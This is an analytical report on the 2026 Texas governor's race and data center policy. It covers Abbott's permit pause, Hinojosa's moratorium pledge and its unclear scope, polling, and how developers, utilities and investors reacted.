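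Reporters had named some of the donors earlier. Ed Roski Jr., a real estate executive, gave $1 million in April 2026, and Kelcy Warren, an energy executive, gave $500,000 in June. Both men's companies had recently announced business deals connected with data centers, the San Antonio Current reported. It also listed $500,000 from Elon Musk and $500,000 from Rhett Bennett of Black Mountain, an energy company that is building data centers across Texas. In January, The Texas Tribune (2026) had listed Black Mountain Power among Abbott's largest donors for the second half of 2025, also with $500,000. The Bennett and Black Mountain Power donations may be the same gift.

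In a narrower tally, E&E News' *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* found that technology executives gave Abbott at least $1.6 million in 2025. That figure is not comparable with the Tribune's $9 million, because many people who profit from data centers work in real estate, energy or construction, and some technology executives have no data centers in Texas.

Abbott did not depend on this money. He began 2026 with $105 million in his campaign fund, so even the full $9 million would have been less than a tenth of that. Donors with indirect ties may have given for reasons unrelated to data centers. The donations are consistent with Hinojosa's charge that Abbott held back to protect the industry. But he issued the August directive after Roski's and Warren's gifts, and it delayed projects across the ERCOT grid.

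## The October pledge, the election and what Hinojosa said after winning

Through the summer Hinojosa, a state representative, repeatedly called on Abbott to impose a moratorium. By late October she was promising to impose one herself. Some of the confusion about her plan arose because news reports in November mixed her own promises with phrases from her campaign's demands on Abbott.

### Before the vote

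On Tuesday, 13 October, Hinojosa challenged Abbott's data center policies at a press conference in Dallas, as Rains (2026) reported in *'People are big mad in Texas'*. Abbott's permit pause had begun three weeks earlier, and the watchdog groups had not yet published their count of the permits TCEQ had kept working on.

They published it on 19 October, and on the 22nd Hinojosa posted a video of about a minute on X. In it she made the broadest version of her pledge, saying that as governor she would issue a moratorium on all data center approvals until the Legislature passed laws to protect Texans. According to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026), her post also accused Abbott of still approving data centers despite his pause. That was a fair description of the previous month but a little out of date by the 22nd, because TCEQ had already suspended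 some of the permits.

*Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) quotes a pre-election promise in almost the same terms. Hinojosa said she would ban all data center approvals until lawmakers had acted, so that Texans could "decide if and how data centers come into our community". Days before the vote, she also made a vaguer vow to "stop the data center takeover".

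In a pre-election interview with the Abilene station KTAB, Hinojosa described the pledge more narrowly. According to Bickerton, she said the moratorium would apply to "any new permits" and that she would have a "moratorium or ban in place until we pass those laws". The word "new" was relevant in Abilene, where crews were already building the Stargate campus.

Before the election, Hinojosa also explained why she thought Abbott's approach was worthless. In Grabien's *Texas Dem Gubernatorial Candidate*, she said he had issued "a temporary pause that most of us understand will go away November 4th" and that real change would require passing laws.

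Her campaign had made the same prediction on its website over the summer. Its *Data Centers* page said "A temporary moratorium is a scam" because Abbott would probably lift his right after the election. Yet on the same page, the campaign called for a moratorium that was also temporary, lasting "until the legislature can meet to put in place real protections". The two passages are consistent if a moratorium is worth having only when laws follow it, as Hinojosa argued elsewhere. The campaign was asking Abbott to issue an executive order and call a special session, and the page does not describe an order that Hinojosa would issue. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) still quoted the page on 28 November, when Abbott had less than two months left in office.

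### After the vote

Hinojosa returned to the subject twice on Thursday, 5 November, two days after she won. At a news conference in Austin, she announced she planned to pause new data center developments until residents had stronger protections, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026). She emphasized community input on future projects and cited rising utility costs. The agenda the station listed repeats much of what she asked for in July.

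The most widely quoted remark came from a CNN interview the same day. "We will have laws to protect Texans," Hinojosa said, and "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers" until those protections exist. *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion* (Quasim, 2026) places the remark in the news conference, but Reuters' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) attributes it to CNN and reports the news conference separately. Reuters is probably right, since TechRadar's *It is not that I hate data centers* names Jake Tapper as the interviewer and quotes neighboring sentences from the same conversation.

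This remark is the closest she came after the election to calling for construction to stop, but it does not mention construction explicitly. "What we are doing with data centers" could mean building them, approving them or giving them tax breaks. A reader who saw only a headline about halting data center "expansion" might think she had made clear which she meant.

The rest of the interview was friendlier to the industry than her October slogans. webindia123's *Texas Governor-elect Hinojosa plans to protect citizens from data centres* (2026) quotes it at greater length, using copy from the Indian news agency ANI. Hinojosa said that Texas had always been a pro-business state, but that under her it "has to be a partnership that benefits Texans". She said she did not hate data centers, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas", and she thought that a strong industry and protections for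 residents were compatible. These remarks don't withdraw the moratorium, but they suggest that she wants approvals to resume under new rules and doesn't intend the moratorium as a first step toward a permanent ban.

### Does the halt cover permits, approvals or construction?

In Texas, a halt on "any new permits" would stop different projects than a halt on "all data center approvals." TCEQ issues permits, while ERCOT's decision that a campus can connect to the grid is an approval that people in the business would not normally call a permit.

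If the imaginary 500 MW campus already had its TCEQ permits and were waiting only for ERCOT, a halt on new permits would not affect it, but a halt on all approvals would stop it until the Legislature acted. The difference between the two versions grew after TCEQ resumed its reviews in November, because every permit it issues before 19 January puts another project in the same position.

The October video is the better guide to what she intends. It was a prepared statement about what she would do as governor, while "any new permits" came from an interview answer. The video also fits her complaint that data centers are using up the state's electricity, since a halt that ignored grid connections would not address that well. Still, she has not said publicly that the narrower wording was a slip.

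Cities approve rezoning and counties approve tax abatements, so a halt to "all approvals," taken literally, would stop a city council from approving a data center that its residents wanted. That seems to conflict with Hinojosa's demand that communities decide "if and how" data centers come. She may mean only approvals by state bodies, but she has not said so. Whether she could enforce either version depends on a governor's legal powers.

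Hinojosa has never clearly said that crews must stop work on data centers already under construction. Most of her statements suggest the halt would apply only to new projects. The KTAB answer was about new permits, the website referred to "new data centers", and the announcement in Austin was about new developments. Only the CNN remark could plausibly include existing construction, and it is too vague to outweigh the others.

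A developer with a half-built campus could still have trouble. Large projects collect approvals over years, and one that has finished its first buildings may need a grid connection for the next ones or an air permit for more gas turbines. Under the October wording, Hinojosa could stall such a project without ordering anyone to stop building. She has not said whether she would exempt projects that have started, or what would count as a start. The cutoff could be clearing land, signing an agreement with a utility or pouring concrete, and the number of projects protected would vary widely depending on which she chose.

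### Does it end when lawmakers meet or when they pass laws?

How long the moratorium would last is clearer than the news coverage makes it look. NewsRadio WFLA wrote that it "aims to last until the Texas Legislature meets in January to pass laws". The Texas Tribune's summary of Foxhall's article similarly describes a moratorium that lasts until lawmakers meet to pass "real protections". Both resemble the website, which in turn resembles the July release in which Gina Hinojosa's campaign asked Abbott to act "until the legislature meets".

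Ending the moratorium when the Legislature met made sense in July, when Abbott could have stopped approvals for six months before the session. That end date would not work for Hinojosa, because her moratorium would expire a week before she could start it. Texas law opens the regular session on the second Tuesday of January in odd-numbered years, which is January 12 in 2027, and she takes office on January 19.

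Each time Hinojosa described her own plans, she used the other end date, the passage of new laws. She told KTAB that the moratorium would last until "we pass those laws", said much the same in the October video, and told CNN that the stop should continue "until we have those protections". So she has settled when the moratorium would end, at least in outline.

Hinojosa has not said which laws would be enough to end the moratorium. Her July list had six items, and the Legislature might pass only three of them, or pass weaker versions of all six. The phrases she used in October and November, such as "laws to protect Texans", set no minimum. She also has not said whether approvals would resume when she signed a bill or only when it took effect, or what would happen if the session ended without one. Taken literally, her words would then extend the moratorium indefinitely, possibly until the next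 regular session in 2029. It would be surprising if she meant that, but she has given developers nothing more definite to plan around.

Some reports in the first days after the election said Hinojosa would "extend" Abbott's freeze or that approvals could "stay" paused. However, the permit pause ended in November, and Kearney and Crooks reported that the state expected to finish the audit at the end of 2026. If that happens, she may have no pause left to extend and would have to start a new one.

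### Does it apply to projects that bring their own power?

None of her statements from October or November mentions data centers that generate their own electricity. Both versions of the pledge, read literally, cover them because an off-grid campus still needs TCEQ permits. The phrase "any new permits" fits such a project better than one waiting for ERCOT.

Hinojosa has neither offered nor ruled out an exemption for data centers that build their own power plants and stay off the grid, and Texas has several very large proposals of this kind. Developers can argue that these projects won't raise anyone's electricity bill or make a blackout more likely, which would answer one of her objections. But her complaints about water, secrecy and residents having no say would still apply, and a gas plant may make a project worse for people who live nearby. Based on her stated reasons, off-grid projects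 have a weak case for an exemption.

### The election result

Hinojosa defeated Abbott on 3 November in what Kearney and Crooks called a "dramatic upset". She is the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship since Ann Richards in 1990 and the first Latina to win it, and she will be the first woman to hold the office since 1995. *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (Walden, 2026) reports that Democrats also won a majority of state leadership positions, and The Dispute Index reports that they will have a majority in the Texas House. These other wins affect the moratorium because its end depends on legislation.

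Before the vote, a headline in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal suggested that data centers could decide the race (The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*). Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told Kearney and Crooks the day before the election that data centers "connect economic development to everyday concerns" such as electricity bills, water supplies and property rights. He said polls showed that rural voters, who were at the center of many of the fights, were unhappy about the spread of data centers.

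### What the polls measured

Of the four relevant polls, Bickerton reports the one from August, which had a margin of error of 2.83 percentage points. Kearney and Crooks give figures for the other three but not their sample sizes.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas/Texas Politics Project, 5–13 August | 1,200 registered Texas voters | Building a data center in their community | 57% opposed (41% strongly), 30% in favor (10% strongly), 14% didn't know |
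| University of Houston, October | Likely Texas voters | Limits on the number of data centers built in Texas | 79% in favor |
| Reuters/Ipsos, published in election week | Registered voters | Importance of limiting construction of data centers that power AI | 42% said very important or the most important issue |
| NBC/SSRS exit poll, November | Voters nationwide | Building a new data center in their community | 76% opposed |

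The polls leave little doubt that data centers were unpopular. But the August poll surveyed registered Texans and the November exit poll surveyed voters across the country, so the rise from 57 percent to 76 percent does not show a trend. The 79 percent figure measures a milder position than either, support for limiting the number of data centers in Texas. Someone who wants a limit may be content to have a data center nearby and does not necessarily favor a moratorium.

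### Did data centers decide the race?

Many of the University of Houston's 79 percent who wanted limits presumably voted for Abbott, since nobody wins a competitive Texas race with about four-fifths of the vote. Abbott was also campaigning on restrictions, so people who wanted limits could consistently vote for him. To gain votes from this issue, Hinojosa needed people to disbelieve Abbott or to want something stricter than he offered. None of the four results measures how many people did either.

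Reuters/Ipsos asked how much people cared, which comes closer to measuring the issue's effect on the result. But the 42 percent combines those who called limits on data centers "very important" with those who called them the most important issue, and a voter can find many issues very important. It would also include voters who cared about data centers but had always planned to vote for Hinojosa, so their concern would not have changed the result.

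The August poll offers some evidence against a simple version of the claim. Abbott was leading Hinojosa, according to the Texas Politics Project's headline for the poll, and 57 percent of the same sample opposed a data center in their community. Widespread opposition had therefore not been enough to put her ahead at that point. The headline also had James Talarico, who had declined to back a moratorium, leading the Republican Ken Paxton for the Senate. The poll doesn't rule out a later effect, because Hinojosa had called for a moratorium only two weeks before it began, and the news about TCEQ's permits came out in October.

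Many other factors could have moved voters between August and November. Quasim lists public education, affordability and the influence of wealthy donors, along with data centers, among the main themes of Hinojosa's campaign. Democrats also did well across the country, in what TechRadar called a "blue tsunami", and a swing like that would have helped her whatever she had said about data centers.

Bickerton cites a Newsweek analysis which found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than colleagues who opposed them. Data centers may have cost them votes, but the same pattern would appear if the supporters were mostly Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. Bickerton also reports that voters in ten states decided 41 measures related to data centers on election day and backed some kind of restriction or ban in the vast majority of them. Because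 a ballot measure separates the issue from the candidates, these results show that people will vote against data centers when asked directly, but they can't show how many would switch parties over the issue.

Data centers plausibly helped Hinojosa, particularly in rural areas where Abbott had been losing support since the summer. Showing that they decided the race would take different evidence, such as a survey of Texans who voted for Abbott in 2022 and Hinojosa in 2026. County returns could also help. If Abbott lost more ground in places like Hood and Hill counties than in similar rural counties with no large data center proposals, data centers would be a likely reason, although people in some of the same areas were also angry with him about high-voltage power lines.

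## How developers, utilities and investors responded

Companies with data center plans in Texas had already faced one halt before Hinojosa won. When Abbott ordered his audit in August, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group for major operators, supported it if it would help separate legitimate projects from speculative ones, according to Argus Media's *Texas halts data center approvals* (2026). The group also urged the regulators to "move swiftly". Dan Diorio, who runs the group's state policy work, said in Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals*, "Done correctly, this review can showcase the good actors."

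The large operators had a reason to welcome a halt that also applied to their own projects. Speculative and duplicate requests were competing with theirs for the limited power that ERCOT could allocate before 2032, and an audit that removed those requests would have been worth a short delay.

Individual companies also supported Abbott. On 10 August he announced that OpenAI would follow his data center standards (San Angelo LIVE!, *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards*, 2026). The governor's office described these as grid, water and community safeguards under the PUC and ERCOT (Office of the Texas Governor, *Open AI to comply with Abbott data center standards*, 2026). By the next day, Meta, Google and Amazon had made pledges about their energy and water use (Weber, *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation*, 2026).

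Most of what Abbott wanted was not yet law, so these promises committed the companies to little that anyone could enforce. Hinojosa made this point in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan*, asking what would happen if the companies didn't comply. She added that when regulated companies "are cheering for the rules", the rules were written for them. That inference is too strong, because a rule that a large operator likes for keeping out weaker competitors may still help a data center's neighbors.

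### What developers did after 3 November

After the election, the Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index. Jess Heck gave the group's statement to the Tribune for Foxhall's article of 4 November. Members could keep building at fully approved sites even under a moratorium, so we can't infer from the statement what they would do with projects still awaiting approval.

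CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, responded in more detail. On 7 November its chief executive, Michael Intrator, wrote to Hinojosa offering to work with her transition team on finishing projects that already had permits and on setting clear, lasting standards for new ones. CoreWeave's head of government affairs, Carl Holshouser, then wrote on LinkedIn that she had made clear that permitted projects could be completed. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres*, could not find any record of Hinojosa saying this and noted that her team had not explained how a pause would work. Holshouser may have been relying on a private conversation, or may have assumed that her references to "new" data centers excluded projects that already had permits.

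Three days after the letter, Intrator told investors on CoreWeave's earnings call that "we do not anticipate any impact from the seismic regulatory shift that's occurred". The company kept its target of 1.85 GW of active power by the end of 2026 and planned $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending for the year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026). Hinojosa takes office nineteen days after the target date, so meeting the target would be weak evidence that a halt won't affect CoreWeave. Projects meant to open in 2028 or later are the ones a long halt could disrupt.

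CoreWeave has also added to its Texas plans since the election, announcing on 3 December that it intended to move into the Lacy Lakeview Data District, a proposed development near Waco that residents have been fighting. It promised to be transparent with the neighbors, according to *CoreWeave announces plans to move into Lacy Lakeview Data District* (Delahunty, 2026). The letter to Hinojosa asked her to protect projects with permits, but the district is still only proposed and could easily need more approvals after 19 January.

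The largest new plan came from SpaceX. A week after the election, Garcia (2026) reported in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* that the company wanted to build a data center and a power plant at Starbase, the South Texas city that SpaceX employees voted to create in 2025. The city had scheduled a public hearing on a possible tax abatement. One version of the Tribune's headline described the project as "sidestepping" a moratorium. Its own power plant might keep the project out of ERCOT's study, but Hinojosa's promised halt to all approvals would still cover it. A tax abatement would also conflict with her demand to end subsidies.

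SpaceX's plan probably predates the election. By July its AI business, SpaceXAI, had already looked at several Texas sites for a data center that could match or exceed its two in the Memphis area, which have about 1 GW of combined capacity, according to a report in The Information that Bickerton cites. Hinojosa's victory did not make SpaceX drop the idea.

Six days before the Starbase plan became public, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had sounded less committed to Texas. "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now," he wrote on X early on 4 November, according to Kearney and Crooks. The post reads as a joke from someone on the losing side. Musk had supported Abbott and spent $158 million promoting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Bickerton cites a CNBC figure of at least $224 million for his total spending in Texas. But Musk does want to put data centers in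 orbit, as Hinojosa's campaign had pointed out in August, so the post also promoted his own plans. He didn't say in it that any Texas project would move.

OpenAI went on what Euronews' *Data centre backlash* (2026) called a "charm offensive" after the midterms. The proposed halt threatened Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, near Abilene. Construction was well underway by mid-October. At the time of the election, the permit for the campus's gas plant allowed 709 MW, less than half of what the site needs, according to Thomas (2026) in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. A halt on all approvals could have left OpenAI with a campus it could legally finish but not fully power. TCEQ removed most of that risk on 19 November by issuing a permit for a much bigger plant.

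Talk of relocation has come mainly from analysts. Brett Knoblauch of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald thought the election made it much more likely that Cipher Digital, a former bitcoin miner that now develops data centers, would sign its next lease outside Texas. Cipher had not announced a move. Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026) names Oracle, Galaxy Digital and Cipher among the companies at risk but quotes none of them. Fermi America, the company behind the huge campus outside Amarillo, is not on the list. Amarillo is outside ERCOT's territory, so a halt on ERCOT connections would not affect Fermi, but a halt on state permits could.

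### Power lines and power plants

American Electric Power (AEP), an Ohio company whose subsidiary AEP Texas owns power lines in the state, responded cautiously to Abbott's August order. It told Argus Media that it respected the governor's focus on growth and reliability and was still assessing its effects. AEP had submitted about 45 GW of prospective demand to ERCOT, nearly a tenth of the queue. It said it was still confident about growth in Texas, citing demand from oil and gas companies and other industries as well as data centers.

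That confidence makes more sense given how such a company earns money. AEP Texas, Oncor and CenterPoint are regulated companies that build and maintain power lines. The PUC sets rates that let them recover their costs plus a return on their investment. If a company spends $1 billion on new lines and the PUC allows a 7 percent return, it earns about $70 million a year on those lines at first, and less as they depreciate.

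A halt on data centers would postpone some of that investment. The company would earn less than planned during the halt, but it would keep earning on the lines it had already built. It could also build lines for other customers, such as oil fields and chip factories, which would add to its earnings in the same way. Wires companies may worry more about losing the $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines that Lieutenant Governor Patrick wanted the PUC to reject in July, since building those lines would earn them a return for decades.

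A generator such as Vistra or NRG Energy has no such guarantee. It sells the output of its power plants in a competitive market, where prices rise when demand grows faster than supply. Many new data centers would therefore raise the price of all the electricity it sells, including the output of plants it built decades ago. Investors had paid more for generators' shares because they expected those higher prices, so the shares can fall as soon as investors expect fewer data centers, long before any project stops.

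A 1,000 MW plant that runs all year sells about 8.8 million megawatt-hours. If a halt lowered the expected price by $5 per megawatt-hour, the owner would expect about $44 million less revenue a year, while its costs would hardly change. The loss would arrive more slowly than this suggests, because generators sell much of their output in advance. Vistra and NRG also sell electricity to Texas households, and cheaper wholesale power would reduce the cost of serving those customers.

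The companies analysts named after the election fit this difference. J.P. Morgan expected project delays to put pressure on Vistra, NRG, Constellation Energy and Talen Energy, according to Reuters. (Bickerton credits this list to Morgan Stanley, apparently misreading the Reuters article.) Morgan Stanley expected investors to move into "more defensive utilities" such as Ameren, Consolidated Edison and Duke Energy, which earn most of their money from regulated service outside Texas. Reuters did not list Oncor, CenterPoint or AEP as likely winners or losers.

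The list also doesn't include any comment from Vistra or NRG about Hinojosa's pledge. AEP's statement is still a useful comparison, but it was about an audit that the state expected to finish within months. A moratorium that stays in place until lawmakers pass new protections could last much longer, and we can't infer from AEP's confidence in August how it would view that.

Companies that sell equipment to power plants are also exposed. Morgan Stanley thought Innio, which makes gas engines, was the most vulnerable to Texas and to slower orders. It expected only a limited effect on GE Vernova, which has a wider range of customers. Engine makers are paid when developers order engines, so a halt that delays new gas plants would quickly reduce their orders.

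### Share prices on 4 and 5 November

Shares of companies that develop data centers fell sharply on 4 November, while the S&P 500 was up between 1 and 2 percent. Early in the session, IREN was down 5.9 percent, CoreWeave 5.4 percent and Galaxy Digital, which owns the Helios campus in West Texas, 4.3 percent. *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that the companies with the largest Texas operations had fallen the most. By about midday, IREN's loss had grown to 9 percent and Cipher was down 18 percent, according to *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026). These are intraday figures, so the closing losses may have been different.

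Several of these companies started out mining bitcoin, which takes large amounts of cheap electricity, so they already have sites and grid connections. They now want to lease these to AI companies that would otherwise wait years for power. Much of their value depends on whether the state lets them use more electricity, and a grid decision can raise or lower their share prices. *Cipher Digital Surges 9% on Conditional ERCOT Status* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Cipher's stock rose 9 percent in September on news that ERCOT had given conditional status to 3.2 GW of its Texas capacity, more than twice the planned size of the Abilene campus. Conditional status is worth much less if an incoming governor has promised to stop approvals.

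The selling soon spread to much larger companies. WBAP's *AI Stocks Tank As Wall Street Fears Hinojosa’s Texas Data Center Freeze* (2026) reported that by 5 November Nvidia's shares had fallen, and that chip and data center stocks pulled the Nasdaq down when trading opened that morning. Euronews reported that semiconductor stocks had plunged worldwide.

Texas was only part of the reason investors were suddenly worried. In 12 states, the candidate who had won or was leading the race for governor had called for a pause on data center development, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. Goldman Sachs estimated that states where Democrats could restrict data centers had about 45 percent of planned US capacity, and that Texas alone had about 25 percent, or a little over half of the capacity in those states.

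TeraWulf's shares were down 4 percent at midday, even though its main AI project is in Kentucky, where Anthropic has signed $19 billion of leases that Google has guaranteed. A moratorium in Texas should, if anything, make a Kentucky site more valuable, so investors had other worries too. Moadel pointed to nervousness about how developers would pay for construction before any tenant moved in.

### What the analysts measured

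Bernstein, an investment research firm, made some of the largest changes when its analyst Gautam Chhugani cut the price targets of all seven bitcoin miners he covers. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share should be worth, usually in about a year. 品傳媒's *德州州長選舉變天衝擊AI資料中心 Bernstein砍7家比特幣礦企目標價* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of CoinDesk's coverage, gives the figures.

| Company | Old target | New target | Cut |
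|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSpark | $24 | $11 | 54% |
| Riot Platforms | $35 | $18 | 49% |
| IREN | $100 | $55 | 45% |
| TeraWulf | $36 | $20 | 44% |
| Core Scientific | $32 | $19 | 41% |
| MARA Holdings | $17 | $10 | 41% |
| Cipher Digital | $23 | $15 | 35% |

Chhugani attributed the cuts to tighter financing and uncertainty about development in Texas, where these companies held or planned more than half of their power capacity. He also changed his method, valuing their AI leasing business at 12 times his 2030 forecast for earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The cuts are therefore a poor guide to how much the Texas election affected each company's value. Cipher's shares fell the most of the companies with reported figures, but its target was cut the least, while the target for TeraWulf, which has a campus in Kentucky, was cut by 44 percent.

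Bernstein had not turned against the sector either. Its reduced price target for IREN was still more than double the stock's price of about $23 on the morning of 4 November.

Chhugani also thought the moratorium could benefit some developers, because large blocks of approved capacity might become scarce and valuable if it continued. CoinDesk named IREN, Riot and Cipher as companies with approved grid connections. Cipher can be on both lists because some of its capacity has approval while other sites are still waiting. A halt would raise the value of its approved capacity and reduce the value of the waiting sites.

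Cantor made a similar argument for Riot, which it considered relatively safe among Texas developers. Riot has power approvals and a grid connection agreement, and it has signed leases at its Rockdale site with the chipmaker AMD and a leading AI laboratory. Knoblauch thought Cipher's prospects had been delayed the longest, but he expected investors to know more in December. Cantor also named TeraWulf, Hut 8 in Louisiana and Keel Infrastructure in Pennsylvania as companies that might attract money leaving Texas.

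In a note on 4 November, a Morgan Stanley team under Stephen Byrd listed Cipher, MARA and Galaxy as the companies with more uncertainty in Texas and planned to re-examine particular sites, including Cipher's Colchis site. Reuters also included SEI in the bank's list of the most exposed developers, and named Applied Digital and TeraWulf as having less at stake in the state. The list shows which companies have a large share of their business in Texas, not how many projects a moratorium would stop.

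Baird, another investment firm, looked at "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power, and counted Oracle among them. It concluded that recent falls in their share prices had "priced in substantial, though clearly not all risk", so it thought the shares could still fall if moratoriums or construction delays actually happened.

The biggest cloud companies might benefit. Analysts told Reuters that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have more resources and more varied locations, and that a slowdown could make the data centers they already own or lease more valuable. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected higher hurdles for new projects to give approved ones "a significant advantage". This may be one reason large operators have responded to both halts more calmly than their investors did. A moratorium slows the growth of a company with plenty of approved capacity but makes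 that capacity more valuable, an offsetting gain that a company with mostly planned projects doesn't get.

By 11 November Morgan Stanley thought the selling had gone too far. According to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026), the bank estimated that about 5 GW of capacity due in 2028 would open in 2029 instead, and expected the large cloud companies to broadly keep their spending plans. This is consistent with its earlier warning about Cipher, MARA and Galaxy, because a one-year delay across the country can be minor for Amazon but very serious for a small developer whose next big lease depends on one Texas site.

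The 5 GW figure covers the whole United States, so the Texas share is smaller, but the summary doesn't include a separate figure for it. Morgan Stanley also estimated that data centers nationwide could be short of 32 GW of power in 2028, a much larger amount and about a third of what developers will need. Many projects may therefore be late for lack of electricity, whatever governors do. J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that permits, power and financing were most uncertain for projects due from 2028 onward.

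CoreWeave's shares rose 20 percent on 11 November, the day after its earnings call, though they were still down 18 percent for the year. Intrator also canceled a scheduled program for selling his own shares, which investors may have taken as a sign of confidence. But he may have canceled it because the price was low. He had already sold $794 million worth at an average price of $96, and on 4 November the shares were trading at about $51.

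### The deposits and the cost of waiting

Kearney and Crooks wrote that Abbott's August order put tens of billions of dollars of planned projects in jeopardy and raised doubts about whether developers would get back hundreds of millions of dollars in grid deposits. Those doubts began three months before the election, and Hinojosa's pledge could leave the money stuck for longer.

The amount is less than the rules would seem to require. At $50,000 per megawatt, the 100 GW of projects that ERCOT's chief executive expected to qualify for Batch Zero would owe $5 billion. Deposits in the hundreds of millions would cover 2 to 20 GW. Either most of the projects had not paid by August, or Reuters was counting only some kinds of financial security.

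The deposits also give developers a reason to stay in Texas. Under the PUC's March draft, the developer of the imaginary 500 MW campus would lose $21 million of its $25 million deposit by withdrawing. If it had borrowed the deposit at 8 percent, staying would cost $2 million a year in interest. Considering the deposit alone, the developer would do better to wait out even a long moratorium.

Besides the deposit, a developer may be paying to keep an option on the land or to hold its place in line for turbines, and it may lose a tenant that needs computing power in 2028 to a site in another state. The developer would also want to know whether the draft's penalty for missed milestones applies when the state caused the delay. For a company with several sites, the cheapest response may be to keep its place in Texas and put its next building somewhere else, which would not look like a cancellation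 or a relocation.

### Trump's response

President Trump had criticized Texas's approach in the week after Abbott's August directive. Abbott then publicized the technology companies' promises to cooperate, as Weber reported. Abbott was a Republican ally running for reelection, so Trump was probably objecting more to the effect on data centers than to who had ordered the pause.

After the election, Trump said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index. That sounds more like an offer to Texas's competitors than a threat to override Hinojosa, and it would not by itself force Texas to approve anything. It could still influence a developer choosing between a site in Texas and one in another state. But a quarter of planned US capacity is a lot to move, and Trump may have fewer willing states to work with than he did in August, because incoming or sitting governors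 elsewhere are also calling for pauses.

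## Permits resume before Hinojosa takes office

Abbott's pause on environmental permits ended ten days after he lost the election. On 5 November, ERCOT told the PUC that it had received answers for 433 of the 465 projects it had asked about in the audit. On Friday, 13 November, Abbott's office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect nearby communities. TCEQ was issuing permits again by the following Monday, Mesa reported.

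Only the environmental permits resumed. In August, ERCOT had stopped giving large new data centers approval to switch on, and it does not appear to have lifted that pause by early December. The audit was also unfinished, and its findings were due on 10 December.

### The case for restarting, and the objections

Abbott's September letter told TCEQ to hold permits until ERCOT "completes its review" and the Texas Water Development Board finishes an audit. ERCOT had collected answers, which is only part of a review, but had not yet reported what they showed. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) describes a notice about ERCOT's work, but nothing about the water board's audit.

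Laura Lopez, a spokesperson for TCEQ, said its staff were reviewing permits as usual again and would judge applications under the relevant state and federal laws. Those laws also applied before the audits. In September, Abbott had argued that TCEQ needed the audits' findings to decide on permits. But TCEQ issued a permit on 16 November, 24 days before ERCOT's findings were due, so it could not have used them unless ERCOT shared its data privately.

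Kathryn Guerra, who runs Public Citizen's campaign to monitor TCEQ, similarly objected that the agency had "begun unilaterally issuing data center permits" without sharing ERCOT's results with communities or explaining how it would use them. "Unilaterally" is unfair, since TCEQ acted on a notice from the governor's office, but the rest of the complaint is hard to rebut. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign, and its *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) says the agency restarted permitting without telling the public. Sam Law of FracTracker Alliance said Texans were "tired of this political theatre" and asked for "a true moratorium".

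Hinojosa predicted that Abbott would lift his pause on 4 November, and he lifted it nine days later. ERCOT's August schedule already had it gathering information through October and November, so it could have finished in mid-November whoever won, and the timing doesn't prove that Abbott planned to wait until just after the election. But the same schedule put the report in December, and Abbott's office chose the earlier date.

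### What ERCOT asked, and what it has yet to report

In a presentation to the PUC on 20 August, ERCOT (2026) divided the audit into an eligibility verification and a community impact review, each with its own report. The 93 percent response rate is for the community impact review, which covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines that have requested at least 25 MW and have not yet switched on. ERCOT included those of 75 MW or more only if they had a provisional place in Batch Zero.

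That limit partly settles the August argument over how many projects the audit covered. The 465 projects are about a quarter of the more than 1,800 in the queue. In April there were 157 data centers and mines between 25 and 75 MW. If that number has not changed much, roughly 300 of the 465 are larger.

Only about 7 percent of companies had answered the PUC's spring survey, but this time a project that didn't answer could lose its grid connection. ERCOT also planned to name the projects that didn't answer in a confidential version of its report. The threat seems to have worked, but 32 projects still had not answered by 5 November. ERCOT told the PUC that it had enough responses for "a statistically meaningful analysis". That is a reasonable standard for describing data centers in general, but Abbott's August directive had set a stricter one by promising that each project would disclose its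 plans before it could move forward.

The eligibility verification is meant to find out which Batch Zero projects are real. Depending on the type of project, a developer may have to show that it controls the site, has ordered equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive, and has binding contracts with builders. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders and bank statements, and it planned to inspect some sites whose developers wanted power before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but ERCOT will disqualify projects from Batch Zero if they fail the verification or don't respond. This would remove some of the speculators who have lengthened the queue.

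ERCOT plans to file both reports on 10 December, and the PUC is due to discuss them on 17 December. It set those dates in August and was still working to them in mid-November.

Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported that the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and its reliability assessment. ERCOT wanted to postpone the forecast until it had settled which projects it could count on, because including many doubtful projects would make the forecast less accurate. Lawmakers convening on 12 January may therefore have the audit's findings before they have the new demand forecast.

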